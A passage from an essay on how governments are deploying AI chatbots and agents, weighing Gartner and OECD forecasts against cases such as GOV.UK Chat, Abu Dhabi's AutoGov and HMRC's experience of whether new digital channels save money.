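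The 23% figure is far below 85%, although comparing portals with organisations is inexact. An agency may have a chatbot on its own website that the portal doesn't show, and some of Gartner's respondents came from outside Europe. Most of the chatbots that do exist are limited. They scored 39.5 out of 100 for maturity because they handle basic questions but give little help with procedures that have several steps. Only 17.3% could hand a user over to a member of staff.

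Officials have overestimated their own chatbot plans before, which is a reason for some caution about the 46% who expect conversational AI to play a critical or significant role. However, expecting a technology to matter is less specific than planning to install it.

### A more cautious forecast in 2024

Gartner's forecasts seem to have become more cautious. When it made its 2024 forecast, its latest survey showed that 25% of governments had deployed generative AI or planned to within 12 months, and another 25% planned to within 24 months. Under those plans, half would have deployed it by early 2026. But Gartner expected fewer than a quarter to offer it to citizens by 2027, because most would start with internal uses.

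So far this looks about right. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), which uses data mostly from 2023 and 2024, 64% of member countries used generative AI for at least one purpose in government. The most common use, in 56% of countries, was supporting civil servants. Only 36% used it to help design or deliver public services, usually for early ideas, user research or prototypes. If 23% of European portals have an AI chatbot of any kind, the share with one built on a language model must be lower.

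The result could still depend on how Gartner counts organisations. The Government Digital Service runs GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about the guidance of many departments. Gartner could count only the Government Digital Service, which would add one British organisation to the total, or it could count every department whose guidance the chatbot uses, in which case most of central government passed the test on the same day.

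### From answering to acting

The two newest forecasts are about AI agents, software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. A chatbot explains how to renew a driving licence, while an agent fills in the form, pays the fee and confirms that the licence is valid.

Gartner (2025) expects 60% of agencies to use AI agents to automate over half of their transactions with citizens by 2029, up from less than 10% in 2025. That is a demanding threshold, because a single successful agent wouldn't be enough unless it handled most of an agency's transactions. The British estimate that 14% of transactions are highly automatable suggests that many agencies are far from this, though agents have improved a lot since 2024. An agent also needs access to the agency's records and payment systems. In Gartner's 2025 survey of officials, 41% named siloed strategies as a key obstacle to digital projects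 and 31% named legacy systems. In the same release as the 60% forecast, Gartner placed AI agents at the "Peak of Inflated Expectations", its term for the stage when enthusiasm exceeds results.

The forecast for 2028 is easier to meet, because a national government that uses one agent to approve routine parking permits could count among the 80%, even if it decides everything else as before. Gartner also predicts that by 2029, 70% of agencies will require explanations and human oversight for all automated decisions that affect services to citizens. People would keep authority over exceptions, appeals and high-risk cases, so a routine permit might still be approved without anyone looking at it.

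### AutoGov and the question of first choice

Abu Dhabi has gone further than most governments. Its TAMM app offers services from more than 30 public bodies. In October 2025 it gained AutoGov, a feature that renews licences, pays utility bills and books routine health appointments, according to the emirate's Department of Government Enablement (2025).

A car owner in Abu Dhabi can turn on AutoGov for her registration, set her preferences and give her consent. When the registration is about to expire, the app renews it without asking her again. In *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services*, Ruba Al Hassan, a senior official in the department, told Rashid (2026) that the aim is for people never to have to think about car registration again. She also said that using AutoGov is optional.

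The nurse would have no good answer if asked which channel she would use first to renew her registration, because she no longer contacts anyone about it. Suppose she deals with government ten times a year, for seven renewals, payments and appointments, two questions, and one dispute about a fine. If AutoGov takes over the first seven, she may well prefer to phone about the other three. A survey might then find that the phone had become more popular just as software took over 70% of her dealings with government. If she had no questions or disputes that year, she might tell the researchers that she hadn't dealt with government at all, and Gartner's survey, which covered only people who had, would leave her out.

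People's use of their own AI agents could also make the survey answers harder to interpret. In a Gartner (2026) survey of companies' customers, 58% of those who use generative AI said they had used it to complete a task on their behalf. If an agent fills in a form on a council's website, the council may record an ordinary website visit, while the resident thinks of it as something her assistant did.

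The channel people choose first would still matter for problems AutoGov can't handle, including most of the ones people find upsetting, but it would be a poor measure of how much AI a government uses.

AutoGov may not need much AI for a simple renewal. Bank standing orders were automatically making payments on fixed dates long before language models existed. The department hasn't published how many people have turned AutoGov on, but it reports that conversational AI on TAMM has completed more than 1.9 million service cases and that the platform saves more than 36 million visits a year. Even if all of those cases fell within one year and each replaced a visit, they would account for only about 5% of the visits saved, so ordinary online services must account for nearly all the rest.

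A system that acts without being asked also creates risks that a chatbot doesn't. Apolitical's *TAMM*, a case study from a learning network for public servants, argues that acting unprompted makes accuracy, consent and oversight more important. If the nurse sells her car and the sale hasn't reached the right database, AutoGov might renew a registration she no longer needs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Abu Dhabi’s AI-native government runs daily life*, reports that the app can also pay parking fines. Someone who would have challenged a wrongly issued fine could find out about it only after the app has paid it.

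Stanciuc thinks the model works only because an absolute monarchy can rebuild the state in a way no democracy could. Abu Dhabi's power to make public bodies cooperate and a budget of $3.5 billion for digital services by 2027 certainly helped, and public trust may have too. Rashid cites a 2026 survey in which 86% of people in the United Arab Emirates trusted their government to do the right thing, compared with 53% across 28 other countries, though people in a monarchy may be reluctant to criticise it to a pollster.

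But a democracy can automate car registration without copying the whole system. The Government Digital Service is exploring whether GOV.UK Chat could carry out simple transactions, and says Ukraine's Diia.AI inspired the idea. Abu Dhabi is now offering its platform to other governments, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi launches TAMM Global to export AI-powered government services worldwide* (2026), which should make it clearer how much of the platform works elsewhere.

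### Do new channels save money?

Similar promises were made about earlier electronic channels. Pieterson (2010), in *Citizens and service channels*, observed that the electronic channels governments had introduced since the 1990s had only added to their costs, because people kept using the older ones.

HMRC's experience since then is more mixed but supports the same conclusion. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, reports in *Customer service* (2024) that people used HMRC's online accounts and app 62 million times in 2016–17 and 199 million times in 2022–23. Yet HMRC cut staff in its largest customer service directorate, which deals with personal tax, by only 4% between 2019–20 and 2023–24.

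One reason is that digital services handle the easy questions first. Between 2019–20 and 2022–23, advisers answered 22% fewer calls, but the average call took 21% longer, so total call time fell by only 6%. The same could happen with a chatbot. If half of calls take 6 minutes and the other half take 22, a chatbot that replaced every short call would halve the number of calls but save only about a fifth of advisers' call time.

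Another reason is that many callers need more than general information. HMRC estimated that 72% of its calls in 2023–24 came from its own failures and delays, from people chasing progress or from customers' mistakes. A chatbot can't tell someone where their late refund is without access to their record, and paying the refund on time would prevent the call. When the auditors tested HMRC's digital assistant, about half of the queries they tried would have needed an adviser.

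Supporters of digital services can reply that calls might have risen much more without them, because frozen tax thresholds were bringing more people into the tax system. They can also point to HMRC's online Child Benefit service, which replaced a largely paper-based one and which the National Audit Office expects to bring significant savings. The OECD reports that Askur, a chatbot in Iceland, handles 90% of people's correspondence with the government's central portal and has significantly reduced calls and emails. An AI agent with access to the man's refund details could also answer his question.

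The Child Benefit service is a good example because it largely replaced the old process. Phone lines are much harder to replace. HMRC closed its Self Assessment helpline for three months in 2023, which freed 350 staff for other work, but some callers couldn't resolve their queries online. In March 2024 it announced further helpline cuts, then halted them a day later after criticism. The government has promised to keep helplines available alongside GOV.UK Chat. That is good for people who need them, but it means the chatbot will save money only if enough people choose to stop calling.

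### Deployment, use and listening

Most of these forecasts count governments or agencies that have introduced a technology, which is weak evidence that anyone uses it. Few governments check whether the technology works, either. Half of OECD countries say that evidence of potential savings informs their decisions to adopt AI, but only 10 of 36 report measuring the impact of any AI they use in government.

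People can't use a service until it exists, and they may use one without knowing its name. In November 2022, only 29% of HMRC's customers had heard of its personal or business online tax accounts, but about 46% of income taxpayers used the personal one in 2022–23. Australia's surge in 2020 also shows that people will turn to chatbots in large numbers when they need help urgently, though many had little alternative because the government's online portal had crashed under the demand.

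Eric Gordon, who has worked with American local governments for nearly two decades, raises a different objection in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (2026). He argues that governments already collect plenty of public comments and rarely act on them. A chatbot gives people more information but doesn't make them feel heard, and he thinks people trust those who listen to them first. In 2022, officials in Evanston, Illinois, received data showing that life expectancy in a mostly Black neighbourhood was 16 years below the city average. They invited residents to examine and discuss the data before publishing it. Gordon credits this with making residents willing to work with the city instead of doubting its figures.

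Gordon doesn't oppose chatbots, and he thinks governments would be misguided not to deploy new technology. He describes a chatbot that community groups in Boston are building from sources local people trust. His argument is about trust in government. In Estonia, that trust had little or no connection with people's willingness to use a chatbot, so listening better might improve trust without making chatbots more popular.

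Chatbots can also help officials listen to the public, to a degree. The Government Digital Service can see that people ask GOV.UK Chat most about tax, driving and benefits, and repeated questions can show which guidance is unclear. If hundreds of pensioners ask whether they have to repay their winter fuel payment, officials can rewrite the page, but they won't learn from those questions whether the pensioners think the income limit is fair.
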